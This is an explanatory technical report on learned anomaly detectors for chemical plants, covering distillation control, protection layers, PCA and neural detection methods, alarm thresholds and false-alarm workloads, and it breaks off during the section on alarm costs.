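# Learned Anomaly Detectors in Chemical Plants: What Live Use and Autonomous Control Would Require

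## How a chemical plant is controlled and protected

A learned anomaly detector is a program that learns from recorded data what a chemical plant's sensor readings look like in normal operation, and raises an alarm when readings depart from that pattern. Any plant that installs one already has automatic controls, alarms, trained operators and emergency shutdown equipment. How much a detector can add, and how much harm it could do by acting on its own, depends on what these safeguards already do. A distillation column, a common piece of equipment, is enough to show most of this.

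### A distillation column and its control loops

Distillation separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. For example, a mixture of methanol and water enters partway up a tall vertical vessel called a column. A heat exchanger at the base, the reboiler, boils the liquid, usually with steam, and the vapour rises. Methanol boils more readily than water, so the vapour grows richer in methanol as it rises, while the liquid running down past it grows richer in water. Another heat exchanger at the top, the condenser, turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid, the distillate, leaves as product. The rest, the reflux, runs back down the column and removes water from the rising vapour. Nearly pure water, called the bottoms, leaves at the base.

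Sensors along the column measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level. A large refinery or ethylene plant typically has 1,000 to 5,000 measured variables, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara. Instruments read most of them every few seconds to every few minutes, but laboratory results on product quality arrive once a shift, a day or even a week. A database called the data historian stores the readings with their times, and learned detectors are trained on this archive.

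Feedback loops do most of the minute-to-minute work. In a feedback loop, a controller compares a measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve to close the gap. The quantity it holds steady is the controlled variable; the flow or heat input it moves is the manipulated variable. Pressure is the easiest case to follow. Boiling in the reboiler adds vapour and raises the pressure, and cooling in the condenser removes vapour and lowers it. So the controller measures the pressure and moves the valve on the cooling water, as Courtemanche explains in *Control Schemes for Distillation Columns*. In its simplest form the rule is

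cooling flow = normal cooling flow + K × (measured pressure − pressure setpoint)

where the constant K, the gain, fixes how strongly the controller reacts. The rule works whatever the cause of the disturbance. Its weakness is that nothing happens until the pressure has already moved.

A column with a given feed has five flows that controllers can adjust: the reflux, the distillate, the bottoms, the vapour from the reboiler and the vapour that the condenser removes. For most columns, *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) recommends using the condenser to control pressure, the distillate and bottoms flows to control the two liquid levels, and the reboiler to control a temperature inside the column. The column needs the temperature loop because, even with pressure and levels steady, the boundary between the methanol-rich and water-rich zones drifts slowly up or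 down until water breaks through at the top or methanol at the bottom. A temperature partway up shows where the boundary lies, because the boiling point of a mixture depends on its composition. Courtemanche's example pairs the temperature with the distillate valve instead. Two identical columns can therefore have quite different normal patterns in their data, depending on how an engineer set up the loops.

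Above these loops a slower layer adjusts their setpoints. In many plants this layer is model predictive control. The controller contains a mathematical model of how each manipulated variable affects each controlled one. At regular intervals, often about a minute, it predicts the plant's course over a coming stretch of time and computes the moves that minimise

Σ (predicted value − target)² + λ Σ (size of move)²

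while keeping every variable within its limits. The weight λ discourages abrupt moves. The controller makes only the first move, takes fresh measurements and starts again. The benefit is largely economic. In Skogestad's methanol example the customer accepts up to 2% water, so the most profitable column puts as close to 2% water into the product as it dares. Good control lets a plant run near such limits, which also leaves less room for a fault to develop unnoticed.

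According to UC Santa Barbara's slides, the basic control loops work over seconds to minutes, and the multivariable layer above them works over minutes to hours. Delays also differ within a single distillation column. Riggs notes that a change in vapour flow from the reboiler shows at the top within a few seconds, whereas a change in reflux takes several minutes to reach the bottom. The normal relation between two sensors therefore includes a time lag.

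### The layers of protection

The feedback loops and the computers that run them form the basic control system, which is also the first layer of protection. The next layers are, in order, alarms that alert an operator, automatic trips, and relief valves (Gould, 2025, *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*). Each should act only if the one before it has failed to keep the process within bounds.

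*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) gives example pressures for a xylene column in a plant design. The basic control system holds the pressure at 0.6 bar above atmospheric. The automatic trip point is 0.9 bar, and the vessel's design limit is 5.3 bar. The control loop responds to any deviation from 0.6 bar within seconds, but it can do no more than open its cooling valve fully, which has no effect if the cooling supply fails.

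The next layer is the alarm system, which compares a measurement with a fixed limit and alerts the operator when the measurement crosses it. The operator must notice the alarm, understand it, choose an action and carry it out before the hazardous event. The process safety time is the time from the start of the fault to that event without intervention. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, advises allowing the operator at most half of it, and never relying on the operator to respond in less than 5 minutes from the control room or 10 minutes out in the plant. Akintoye and Harrow apply a stricter minimum of 20 to 30 minutes, from the alarm guideline EEMUA 191.

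Their column gives an operator far less than twenty minutes. They estimated the time left by dividing the distance to the design limit by the rate of change. The pressure can rise 4.4 bar, from 0.9 to 5.3 bar, before it reaches the limit, so an operator would have twenty minutes only if it rose by no more than 0.22 bar a minute on average. When they closed the valve on the overhead vapour line in a dynamic simulation, the pressure rose much faster than that. A loss of liquid in the column's base and an overheating compressor also left too little time. For all three hazards, they concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as a layer of safety protection.

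A learned detector could hardly help with this fault by raising the alarm sooner. Akintoye and Harrow count the time from the 0.9 bar setting, so a perfect detector that fired at the first movement from 0.6 would gain only the time the pressure takes to climb 0.3 bar. At a steady rate of rise, that would add about a fifteenth to the time they count. Earlier warning is far more useful for slow faults, such as a condenser fouling over weeks, because they take a long time to trip any limit.

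Bridges's reason for keeping a person in the sequence is that people can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. To maintain that ability, Bridges wants a written troubleshooting guide for each alarm that person must respond to, with a step for deciding whether the alarm is real. Bridges also wants enough practice to bring the chance of failing to respond in time below one in ten, which may mean one drill per operator per alarm per year. Such a guide is easier to write for a limit alarm, whose meaning engineers know in advance, than for an anomaly score that could have fifty causes.

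The safety instrumented system uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by shutting off the heat to the reboiler. UC Santa Barbara's *Overview of Control System Design* describes its actions as drastic and a last resort. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives typical speeds for the components. A directly mounted pressure sensor takes 0.5 to 1 second, the logic at most a second or two, and a pneumatic shutdown valve 0.5 to 1 second per inch of its size. At those speeds, a ten-inch valve would close roughly 6 to 13 seconds after the pressure crossed the limit. Shutdowns triggered by temperature are slower, because the metal sheath around a thermometer alone can delay the reading by 5 to 40 seconds.

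Engineers keep this system separate from the basic control system so that one failed instrument does not disable both. If the column's pressure transmitter sticks at 0.6 bar, the controller has no error to correct, and an alarm that uses the same transmitter stays silent while the real pressure climbs. Only a trip with its own transmitter still works. A learned detector that reads the historian usually lacks this independence, because it relies on the same instruments as the control loops. The formal requirements for safety instrumented systems, covered in later sections, largely concern this independence.

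The last safeguard is the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it. It needs no power or software and vents the column's contents, normally to a flare or another safe place. In *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column…*, the safety consultancy Kenexis credits mechanical safeguards for the good safety record of columns and says that well-designed columns almost never have an instrumented trip against overpressure. Akintoye and Harrow's column does have one, so practice varies.

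These layers protect a plant only if people maintain them and keep them in service. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an accident that caused tens of millions of dollars in damage at a plant designed with several layers of protection. Operators had switched the pressure control to manual and bypassed the high-pressure interlock to keep a slurry moving so it would not solidify, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked.

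### Anomalies, faults and failures

Terms for plant problems vary between authors. A fault is a physical or instrument defect, such as a clogged line or a drifting sensor. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the glossary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent interruption of a system's ability to perform its function. A condenser with scale building up in its tubes has a fault, but it has not failed until it can no longer condense. An anomaly is a stretch of readings that departs from normal operation, whatever its cause. In some older work, a fault is the abnormal reading itself. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, by Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, uses this definition and calls the defect behind the reading, such as a broken pump, the root cause.

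Anomalies and faults need to be distinguished because they do not always occur together. A deliberate change of feed produces an anomaly without a fault, and a fault may exist for a while before any reading shows it. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, deliberately induced disturbances in a laboratory column and named this interval the blind phase. In one run, they introduced a fault in the cooling water supply after 50 minutes. The column never recovered, the reboiler ran dry and they had to shut the column down. A detector that reads only the sensors cannot raise a justified alarm during the blind phase.

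Dealing with an abnormal event involves three tasks: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing what and where it is, and choosing and carrying out a response. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the temperature reading inside the methanol column may fall because the feed contains more methanol, in which case the controller is right to add steam. It may also fall because the thermometer has begun to read low, in which case the controller still adds steam and drives water up into the product. A detector could correctly flag both events, but an operator who knew only that something was wrong would not know whether to leave the control loop alone or take it out of service.

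Venkatasubramanian and colleagues observed in 2003 that computers had taken over the routine opening and closing of valves, but these three tasks remained largely manual. They called automating them the next grand challenge for control engineers.

### What single-sensor alarms miss

The usual alarm compares one variable with one constant limit (Wang, Yang and Shah, 2016). The textbook chapter *Process Monitoring* gives the example of a storage tank with a warning at 85% full and a more urgent alarm at 95%. It also describes checks for readings that change faster than is physically possible and for readings that stay suspiciously constant. Each of these alarms and checks examines one sensor at a time.

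A thermometer that reads low defeats most of these safeguards. As its reading drifts down, the controller adds steam until the reading returns to the setpoint, so the faulty sensor looks normal. Steam use rises and the nearby trays run a little hotter, perhaps all within their own limits. The evidence of the fault is in the combination of readings, because that much steam does not normally go with that temperature.

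Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, illustrate the point with two quality measurements that have a correlation of 0.8. One batch lies inside the limits on both, and yet the customer complains about it, because the two values do not belong together. The arithmetic is short. Let z₁ and z₂ be two readings, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its normal average. With a correlation of 0.8, the distance of a pair from normal operation, squared, is

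D² = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36

D² is 4.4 if both readings are 2 standard deviations high, but 40 if one is 2 high and the other 2 low. For normally distributed readings, 99% of pairs from normal operation have a D² below 9.2. Conventional limits at 3 standard deviations would flag neither pair. Kourti and MacGregor also simulated a polyethylene reactor with fouling in its first zone. A joint chart of five product properties caught two observations that separate charts of those properties would have missed.

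Engineers can write some of these relations down without any learning. *Process Monitoring* describes two connected units whose mass balances fail to close by 25% and −34%, although the balance around both together closes to within 4%. A flow sensor on one of the two streams between the units is probably wrong, since its error would cancel in the overall balance. Such checks work very well where they exist, because conservation of mass holds under all conditions. But a plant with 1,000 sensors has about half a million sensor pairs, and most of the relations between them follow from equipment, controller settings and operating habits that nobody has written as equations. A learned detector can pick these up from the historian. However, a learned relation holds only for the kinds of operation in the record, and a sound plant can start operating in ways the record doesn't cover whenever its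 managers change the product.

### Four degrees of authority

A program's ability to detect trouble is separate from its authority to act on it. That authority can take four forms, and the fouled condenser example shows how they differ.

- Offline analysis: an engineer runs the program on historian data and finds that the condenser began to foul in March. Nothing in the running plant depends on the result.
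- Advice to an operator: the program runs on live readings and displays a warning, perhaps with a suggested remedy. The operator decides what to do and does it.
- Changes an operator approves: the program prepares a specific change, such as a lower steam setpoint, and the control system carries it out once the operator confirms.
- Unattended action: the program changes the setpoint or valve itself, with no confirmation.

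Moving from advice to approval is a bigger change than it looks, because the operator only has to check a response instead of working one out. After fifty sound proposals in a row, the operator may approve the next with little checking.

Every feedback loop and every trip already acts without an operator. An engineer can tell in advance what a pressure trip will do at 0.9 bar, but it is much harder to list every combination of readings that would push a learned detector's score over its threshold.

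Companies that want more autonomy tend to move through these degrees in order. The chemical maker Evonik and the automation supplier Siemens plan to start new functions in observing and advisory modes before letting them act within fixed safety boundaries, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*. The article also describes a butadiene distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Japan, where Yokogawa's engineers trained a learned controller on a simulator. Operators then entered its suggested moves by hand, and in early 2022 it controlled the column directly for 35 days. ENEOS still uses it. However, it controls two valves, and it took over steady regulation, not fault diagnosis.

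## How a learned detector turns sensor readings into alarms

A learned detector reduces the readings of tens or hundreds of sensors to a single number, the anomaly score. It raises an alarm when the score goes above a threshold and stays there. Research papers focus on the algorithm that computes the score, but the steps before and after it can matter as much.

### Preparing the readings

Training starts with a query to the data historian, whose records can differ from what the instruments measured. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes common ways this happens. A weekly laboratory result, retrieved at hourly intervals, becomes 168 values of which only one is a measurement. A signal's name may suggest a raw reading when the historian actually stores a filtered or calculated one. Older records may have been compressed to save storage, so the historian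 kept only some of the readings and software now fills the gaps by interpolation. A detector trained on these smoothed records may later treat the ordinary noise of live readings as abnormal. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) notes that compressing each variable separately usually destroys the relations between variables, which a detector needs.

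An engineer then picks the reference period, the part of the record that represents normal operation. MacGregor and Kourti, who call this choice critical, use times when the plant performed well and leave out any event that the detector should catch later. A common cleaning rule, which deletes values more than three standard deviations from the mean, works badly when a plant makes more than one product. Suppose a tray temperature sits at 70 °C for one grade and 80 °C for another, and varies by half a degree around each. The pooled record has a mean of 75 °C and a standard deviation of about 5 °C. The rule then accepts anything from 60 to 90 °C, and the center of that range is 75 °C, where the column never runs. Engineers can instead train a detector for each product, or include the product among its inputs. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical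 Systems* (2026) takes this approach with neural detectors and tests them on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993 that most researchers in the field use. The simulated plant can make its two liquid products in equal parts by mass or in a ratio of 90 to 10, depending on the operating mode.

Scaling comes next, because a pressure in pascals would otherwise outweigh a temperature in degrees. The usual scale, as in the previous section's example, is the number of standard deviations from the mean, with both statistics taken from the reference period. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process and a real sodium test loop. It scales most of the per-sensor scores by the median and the typical distance from the median instead, which a few extreme values barely change.

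The baseline used to scale sensor readings can determine whether a detector works. *UTOPYA* (Pessoa, Amblard and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural detector for batch distillation, in which a column processes one charge of liquid at a time. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous window of data scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Scaling each run by its own first five minutes raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.832. An earlier version that rescaled every window by its own mean and variance fell to about 0.52, because a temperature that is ten degrees too high throughout a window looks normal once the window's mean is subtracted.

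The last preparatory step cuts the record into time windows, since a single reading cannot show a trend. Pessoa and colleagues use two-minute windows of 120 readings, one per second, and start a new window every 30 seconds. Blakely's forecasting network takes 50 readings at 30-second intervals, or 25 minutes. Faults in continuous distillation develop over roughly 10 to 60 minutes, according to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026), and the window should match that time scale. A two-minute window contains almost none of an hour-long drift, while an hour-long window contains all of it but delays the alarm, because it mixes the first minutes of a fault with a long stretch of normal data.

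### Principal component analysis

The classical method begins with the distance that the previous section computed for two correlated quality measurements. In its general form this is Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of their averages over the reference period, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives a deviation more weight if the readings vary little in that direction during normal operation.

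Take two thermometers on neighbouring trays of the methanol column. Both readings are standardised, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

T² = (z₁² − 1.8 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.19

If both thermometers read two standard deviations high, the reading is (2, 2) and T² is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. If one reads two standard deviations high and the other two low, the reading is (2, −2) and T² is 15.2 / 0.19, or 80. The 99% limit is still 9.2, so the detector flags only (2, −2), although neither thermometer is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

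The figure of 9.2 comes from the chi-squared distribution and assumes that the engineer knows m and S exactly. In practice they are estimates from n past readings of q sensors, and MacGregor and Kourti give the corrected limit:

limit = [(n − 1)(n + 1) q / (n (n − q))] × F

where F is the 99% point of the F distribution with q and n − q degrees of freedom. For two sensors and 100 readings the limit rises only to 9.9. For fifty sensors and 100 readings it is about 195, whereas the uncorrected limit would be 76 and would produce a flood of false alarms. Even the corrected formula treats the readings as independent. Temperatures taken 30 seconds apart are nearly copies of each other, so a day's record holds far less information than its 2,880 rows suggest.

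T² also has trouble when sensors nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two thermometers on the same tray have a correlation of 0.999. If one reads 0.08 standard deviations high and the other 0.08 low, T² is 12.8, and the detector raises an alarm over a disagreement no operator would care about. With hundreds of overlapping sensors, S may have no inverse.

Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this by separating the directions in which the plant normally moves from the rest. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised readings, t₁ = p₁ᵀz, that varies most over the reference period, with the weights p₁ scaled to length one. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Mathematically, the weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, and the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the components are its eigenvalues. The engineer keeps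 the first A components and rebuilds the readings from them alone:

ẑ = t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + t_A p_A

Two numbers then go on two charts:

T²_A = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_A²/λ_A

SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (z_q − ẑ_q)²

T²_A measures how far the plant has moved along its usual directions, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far it has deviated from them. The SPE is a sum over all sensors, and the tiny disagreement between the duplicate thermometers adds only 0.013 to it, so the disagreement no longer causes an alarm by itself.

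For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, the first component is their sum divided by √2. It has a variance of 1.9 out of a total of 2, or 95%. The second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.1. Keeping only the first gives these results:

| Reading | T² on both components | T² on the first component | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% limit | 9.2 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
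| (2, −2) | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0 |

With one component, the reading (2, −2) has a T² of zero, the most ordinary value possible, but its SPE is twelve times the limit. The reading (4, 4), which could occur when both trays overheat together, is too extreme but follows the usual pattern, so its SPE is zero and the SPE chart misses it. MacGregor and Kourti therefore recommend running both charts.

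After an alarm, an engineer can see how much each sensor contributed to the score. MacGregor and Kourti simulated a polyethylene reactor whose second zone gradually fouled, and used partial least squares, a relative of PCA that favours variation related to product quality. Both charts went over their limits soon after the fouling began, before any laboratory result was available. The largest contributions to the SPE came from the temperature at the exit of the second zone and the temperature of its coolant, which would lead an operator to suspect poor heat transfer. In the two-thermometer example, though, each sensor contributes 4 to the SPE of 8, so an engineer can tell that the thermometers disagree but not which one is wrong.

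### Neural detectors

PCA describes relations between sensors as straight lines. This is often accurate enough over a narrow operating range, but the relation between temperature and composition in a column is curved, so a straight line fits less well over a wide range. Neural networks can learn curved relations. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, compared 27 neural detectors: nine based on reconstruction, five on forecasting, ten on generative models and three hybrids. Each family computes its anomaly score differently.

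Most advanced detectors work by reconstruction, according to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026). The typical network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a window of readings into a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the window from that list. Training on normal data adjusts both halves until normal windows come back nearly intact. The score is the reconstruction error,

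score = sum of (actual reading − rebuilt reading)²

This is the SPE again, with a network in place of the principal components. An autoencoder with only linear operations learns the same directions as PCA. The length of the compressed list, four numbers in Blakely's autoencoder, matters a great deal, because the network rebuilds even normal data poorly if the list is too short and can copy anomalies as well as normal data if it is too long. Pessoa and colleagues trained a decoder on normal windows only and got an AUROC of 0.695. They attributed this score to slow drifts, which the decoder could reproduce with little error.

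A forecasting detector predicts the next sensor readings from recent ones, and its score is the difference between the forecast and the actual readings. Blakely's version is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory forward and updates it at each time step. Forecasting works well for sudden faults, such as a pump that trips, but less well for slow ones. If a thermometer's reading drifts down by a tenth of a degree a day, the recent readings already contain the error, so the forecast does too.

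Blakely documented a similar gap in a simpler detector, which scores how fast each sensor's reading changes. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between successive readings, so the detector's AUROC on this type of disturbance was 0.500, no better than chance. When the disturbance pinned sensors at a fixed value, the AUROC fell to about 0.44, because a frozen sensor's reading changes less than a healthy one's. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels, separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. A plant that runs two detectors therefore gains more if they measure different things.

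Generative detectors learn the probability distribution of normal data. A variational autoencoder compresses a window into a range of plausible codes instead of a single one, and its decoder produces for each reading an expected value μ and a spread σ. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which for bell-shaped noise is, up to a constant,

score = sum of [(reading − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ]

An error counts for more where the network predicts a small σ. In the first term, an error of one unit weighs a hundred times more on a sensor with σ = 0.1 than on one with σ = 1. A generative adversarial network instead trains a generator, which produces artificial windows, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The score is either the discriminator's estimate that the new window is fake or the distance from that window to the closest one the generator can produce. Searching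 for the closest window takes extra computation at every step.

One-class detectors skip reconstruction. They train a network f to map all normal windows close to a point c, and the score is the squared distance of a new window from it:

score = ‖f(x) − c‖²

The designer has to restrict the network, since otherwise it could map every input to c and the score would always be zero. Another approach trains the network on normal data to do an artificial task, such as recognising which of several transformations was applied to a window. The network is less certain on anomalous data, so low certainty serves as the anomaly score. Hybrids combine two of these ideas, for example by passing an autoencoder's compressed codes to a one-class classifier. The ranking of the families depends on the plant and the metric.

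### From many scores to one alarm

Many detectors produce one score per sensor, and how they combine these scores determines which faults they can catch. Suppose 143 sensors normally score 1 each and a fault raises one of them to 30. The average rises only to 1.2, while the maximum rises to 30. The maximum is far more sensitive, but a single noisy instrument can also set it off. Blakely's compromise is the mean of the 30 largest scores, which in this example rises from 1 to about 2. Blakely tried 3, 10, 20, 30 and 50 on the sodium loop, and 10 and 20 did worse than either 3 or 50, so choosing the best number is not simply a matter of balancing the average against the maximum. The setting also does not transfer neatly to the simulator, because 30 sensors are a fifth of the loop's 143 channels but more than half of the simulator's 53.

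The detector then compares the combined score with the threshold. T² and SPE have theoretical limits, but neural scores follow no standard distribution, so engineers usually take a high percentile of the scores on normal data. The choice of percentile depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed faults. The normal data should come from a period that the detector did not train on. A large network fits its training data closely and gives it low scores, so a threshold based on those scores will be too low for new data. Blakely set thresholds on training data and acknowledges that this caused an unmeasured bias.

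Finally, many systems raise an alarm only if the score stays high. Requiring three consecutive readings above the threshold, taken 30 seconds apart, delays a true alarm by one minute. If each normal reading had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, three in a row would do so one time in a million. Real scores are not independent, because two 120-second windows that start 30 seconds apart share three quarters of their data. False flags therefore come in clusters, and the rule removes fewer of them than it would if scores were independent.

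A cumulative sum can wait for evidence without discarding small deviations. One version that MacGregor and Kourti describe updates a running total C with the square root of T²:

C = max(0, previous C + T − k)

and raises an alarm when C passes a limit h. Take k = 2 and h = 4 for the two thermometers, whose T averages about 1.25 in normal operation, so that C usually stays near zero. If a small fault lifts T to a steady 2.5, T² is 6.25 and never reaches its limit of 9.2. The sum grows by 0.5 at each reading and passes 4 at the ninth. This suits slow faults such as a fouling condenser.

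### How feedback control hides a fault

Feedback control can remove a fault's effect from the variable where an engineer would look for it first. Suppose scale builds up in the methanol column's reboiler and reduces its heat transfer coefficient by 20%. The heat that reaches the liquid is

heat = coefficient × area × (steam temperature − liquid temperature)

Less heat means less vapour, so the tray temperature starts to fall. The controller opens the steam valve until the temperature is back at its setpoint. To deliver the same heat as before, the temperature difference across the reboiler has to grow by a quarter, for instance from 20 to 25 °C. The tray temperature now looks normal, and the effect of the scale shows up in the steam pressure and valve position instead. The tray temperature drops and trips its alarm only after the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate,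 perhaps months after the scale began to form.

MacGregor and Kourti describe this as a transfer of variability from important variables to less important manipulated ones. Hartung and colleagues saw it in pilot-plant data in their 2026 study, where controllers suppressed the deviations in controlled variables, and the faults appeared in flows and reboiler duties instead. A detector for a column therefore needs the manipulated variables (valve positions, steam flow, reflux flow and cooling water) among its inputs.

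Routine data preparation can easily remove the signals that an operator or controller can command. Some of Blakely's detectors could handle only 20 to 30 channels, and choosing the channels with the highest variance would have left out every one of these signals, so Blakely selected channels from each group of equipment instead. Tests can also miss how controllers react to a disturbance. Blakely added artificial disturbances to recorded data, so no controller reacted to them, and it is unclear whether this made them easier or harder to detect.

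Including the manipulated variables creates a problem, since they also move when nothing is wrong. If colder feed enters the column, the controller correctly adds steam. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) argues that conventional methods, which use only static relations between variables, cannot tell such a change from a fault and raise unnecessary alarms. Its proposed detector also monitors how fast the variables change, because the control action may unfold differently after a fault than after a normal change in conditions. Measuring the cause of the change also helps. If feed temperature is an input, the detector can learn that extra steam is normal when the feed is cold and flag extra steam at other times.

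Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, suggest that separate charts for controlled and manipulated variables may make it easier to understand both a disturbance and the controller's response to it. With the fouled reboiler, a change on the chart of manipulated variables but not on the chart of controlled variables would show that the controller is compensating for something. The valve's distance from fully open would also suggest how urgent the problem is, because it shows how much more the controller can compensate.

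A detector trained on data from a controlled plant also learns relations created by the controller. In a distillation column, more reflux makes the distillate purer, but if operators or a controller add reflux whenever purity falls, the recorded data may show high reflux together with low purity. This reversed relation does no harm at first, because the detector only has to recognise the usual pattern. But when an engineer retunes the loop or an operator switches it to manual, the pattern changes even though the column has no fault, and the detector may raise a false alarm.

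### Adding physics and other kinds of data

Adding relations that hold whatever the controller does can make a detector less dependent on patterns in the recorded data. *Advancing chemical manufacturing processes through data-driven approaches* (Kottavalasa and Snidaro, 2025) describes a monitor for a polyethylene reactor that combines PCA with a heat balance. When the measured heat flows no longer balance, the reactor is producing excess heat, an early sign that its contents may be decomposing. The method gives operators time to act, but only for faults that involve heat. The same check could be used on a distillation column, where the heat from the reboiler minus the heat that the condenser and products carry away should stay close to a known value.

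Batch columns make learning harder because their temperature profile changes throughout the run, leaving no steady state to serve as normal. MacGregor and Kourti describe the classical method, which is to subtract the average course of past good batches and apply PCA to what remains. They tried it on an industrial polymerisation reactor with 25 batches, ten variables and 83 time steps. They trained on the 23 good batches and replayed the other two. One exceeded the T² limit after 15 steps, long before the laboratory could have tested the product. Two bad batches are weak evidence, and MacGregor and Kourti note that a reliable limit usually needs more than 50 good ones.

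UTOPYA, the 2026 detector by Pessoa and colleagues, is a much more ambitious attempt at the same problem. It uses the laboratory batch column data of Arweiler and colleagues, whose blind phase the previous section described. The model has 15.2 million parameters. The version with the best results combined five kinds of input: 29 sensor and valve signals, sound recordings, the run's settings, written notes, and the molecular structure of the liquids. A separate network turns each input into a list of 128 numbers. The settings, notes and molecules stay the same throughout a run, and together they form a context c that adjusts how the model treats the other inputs:

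z′ = γ(c) × z + β(c)

where z is the list from the sensors or the sound, and γ and β are learned functions of the context. The reason for this step is that 80 °C at the top of the column is expected for a water-rich mixture and abnormal for a mixture of ethanol and propanol. The model then merges the lists in a weighted average, with weights that depend on the run, and leaves out any input that is missing. From the merged list it estimates the probability of an anomaly, the phase of the fault and the course of the sensors over the next 60 seconds.

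Physics enters through two penalties during training. One is the average squared jump between successive forecast values, because a column full of liquid cannot change temperature abruptly. The other covers four pairs of thermometers from the reboiler to the top:

penalty = average of max(0, upper temperature − lower temperature)²

This penalty is zero as long as the model forecasts a column that is hotter at the bottom than at the top. Both penalties apply to the model's forecasts and shape what it learns. They do not check the plant itself, so neither would raise an alarm if the real temperatures became inverted. Real inversions can be legitimate during start-up, so Pessoa and colleagues discourage them in the forecasts without forbidding them.

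The reported AUROC gain from the penalties is 0.054, from 0.663 to 0.717, in tests run before the final data split. The higher figure is the best of three training runs with different random seeds, which also determined which experiments were used for training and which for testing. The three runs ranged from 0.671 to 0.717 and averaged 0.692, which puts the gain nearer 0.03. Pretraining the sensor network on unlabelled data and then training the model on obvious faults before blind-phase ones gave a larger gain, with three runs averaging 0.819.

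For the main results, Pessoa and colleagues trained on 55 runs and tested on 20 others at operating conditions absent from the training set. About 15% of the test windows were anomalous, so a detector that guessed at random would have an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of about 0.15.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| UTOPYA | 0.832 | 0.474 |
| Autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.216 |
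| LSTM autoencoder | 0.591 | 0.157 |
| PCA (T² and SPE) | 0.586 | 0.159 |
| Isolation forest | 0.536 | 0.116 |

The isolation forest, a classical method, scores a reading by how few random cuts are needed to separate it from the others. The comparison favours UTOPYA because it learned from fault labels, which the other four methods do not use, and 41 of its 55 training runs contained faults. A plant with few recorded faults could not train UTOPYA in the same way.

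The written notes are a more serious concern because they may give the model part of the answer. Pessoa and colleagues cite "reflux interrupted at minute 15" as an example of an operator's note, but in a live plant nobody can write that until someone has noticed the fault. The experiments do not show how much this matters, because none removed only the notes from the full set of inputs. Sensor data alone gave an AUROC of 0.747, and adding the settings and notes left it at 0.746. All the partial combinations scored between 0.69 and 0.76, and only the full set reached 0.832.

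UTOPYA also scores whole runs by combining the highest anomaly probability in a run with the size of the forecast errors. This raised the AUROC for runs from 0.781 to 0.874. The test set has 12 runs with faults and 8 without, which makes 96 pairs of a faulty and a fault-free run, so the improvement amounts to about nine more pairs ranked correctly.

The model's F1 score for windows was 0.492 at the best threshold. Pessoa and colleagues conclude that it is better suited to flagging suspicious periods for an operator than to working as an autonomous alarm. They did not measure how long the model takes to detect a fault after it begins, so its results cannot yet be compared with a process safety time.

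## The costs of false alarms and missed faults

Researchers report false alarms as a false-positive rate, the share of normal readings that a detector flags. The number of false alarms operators deal with also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A detector that scores a column every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it raises about 3 false alarms a day, and at 1% about 29.

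### From a rate to a number of alarms

The same rate produces very different workloads at different decision intervals:

| Time between decisions | Decisions per day | False alarms per day at 0.1% | False alarms per day at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 3 minutes | 480 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

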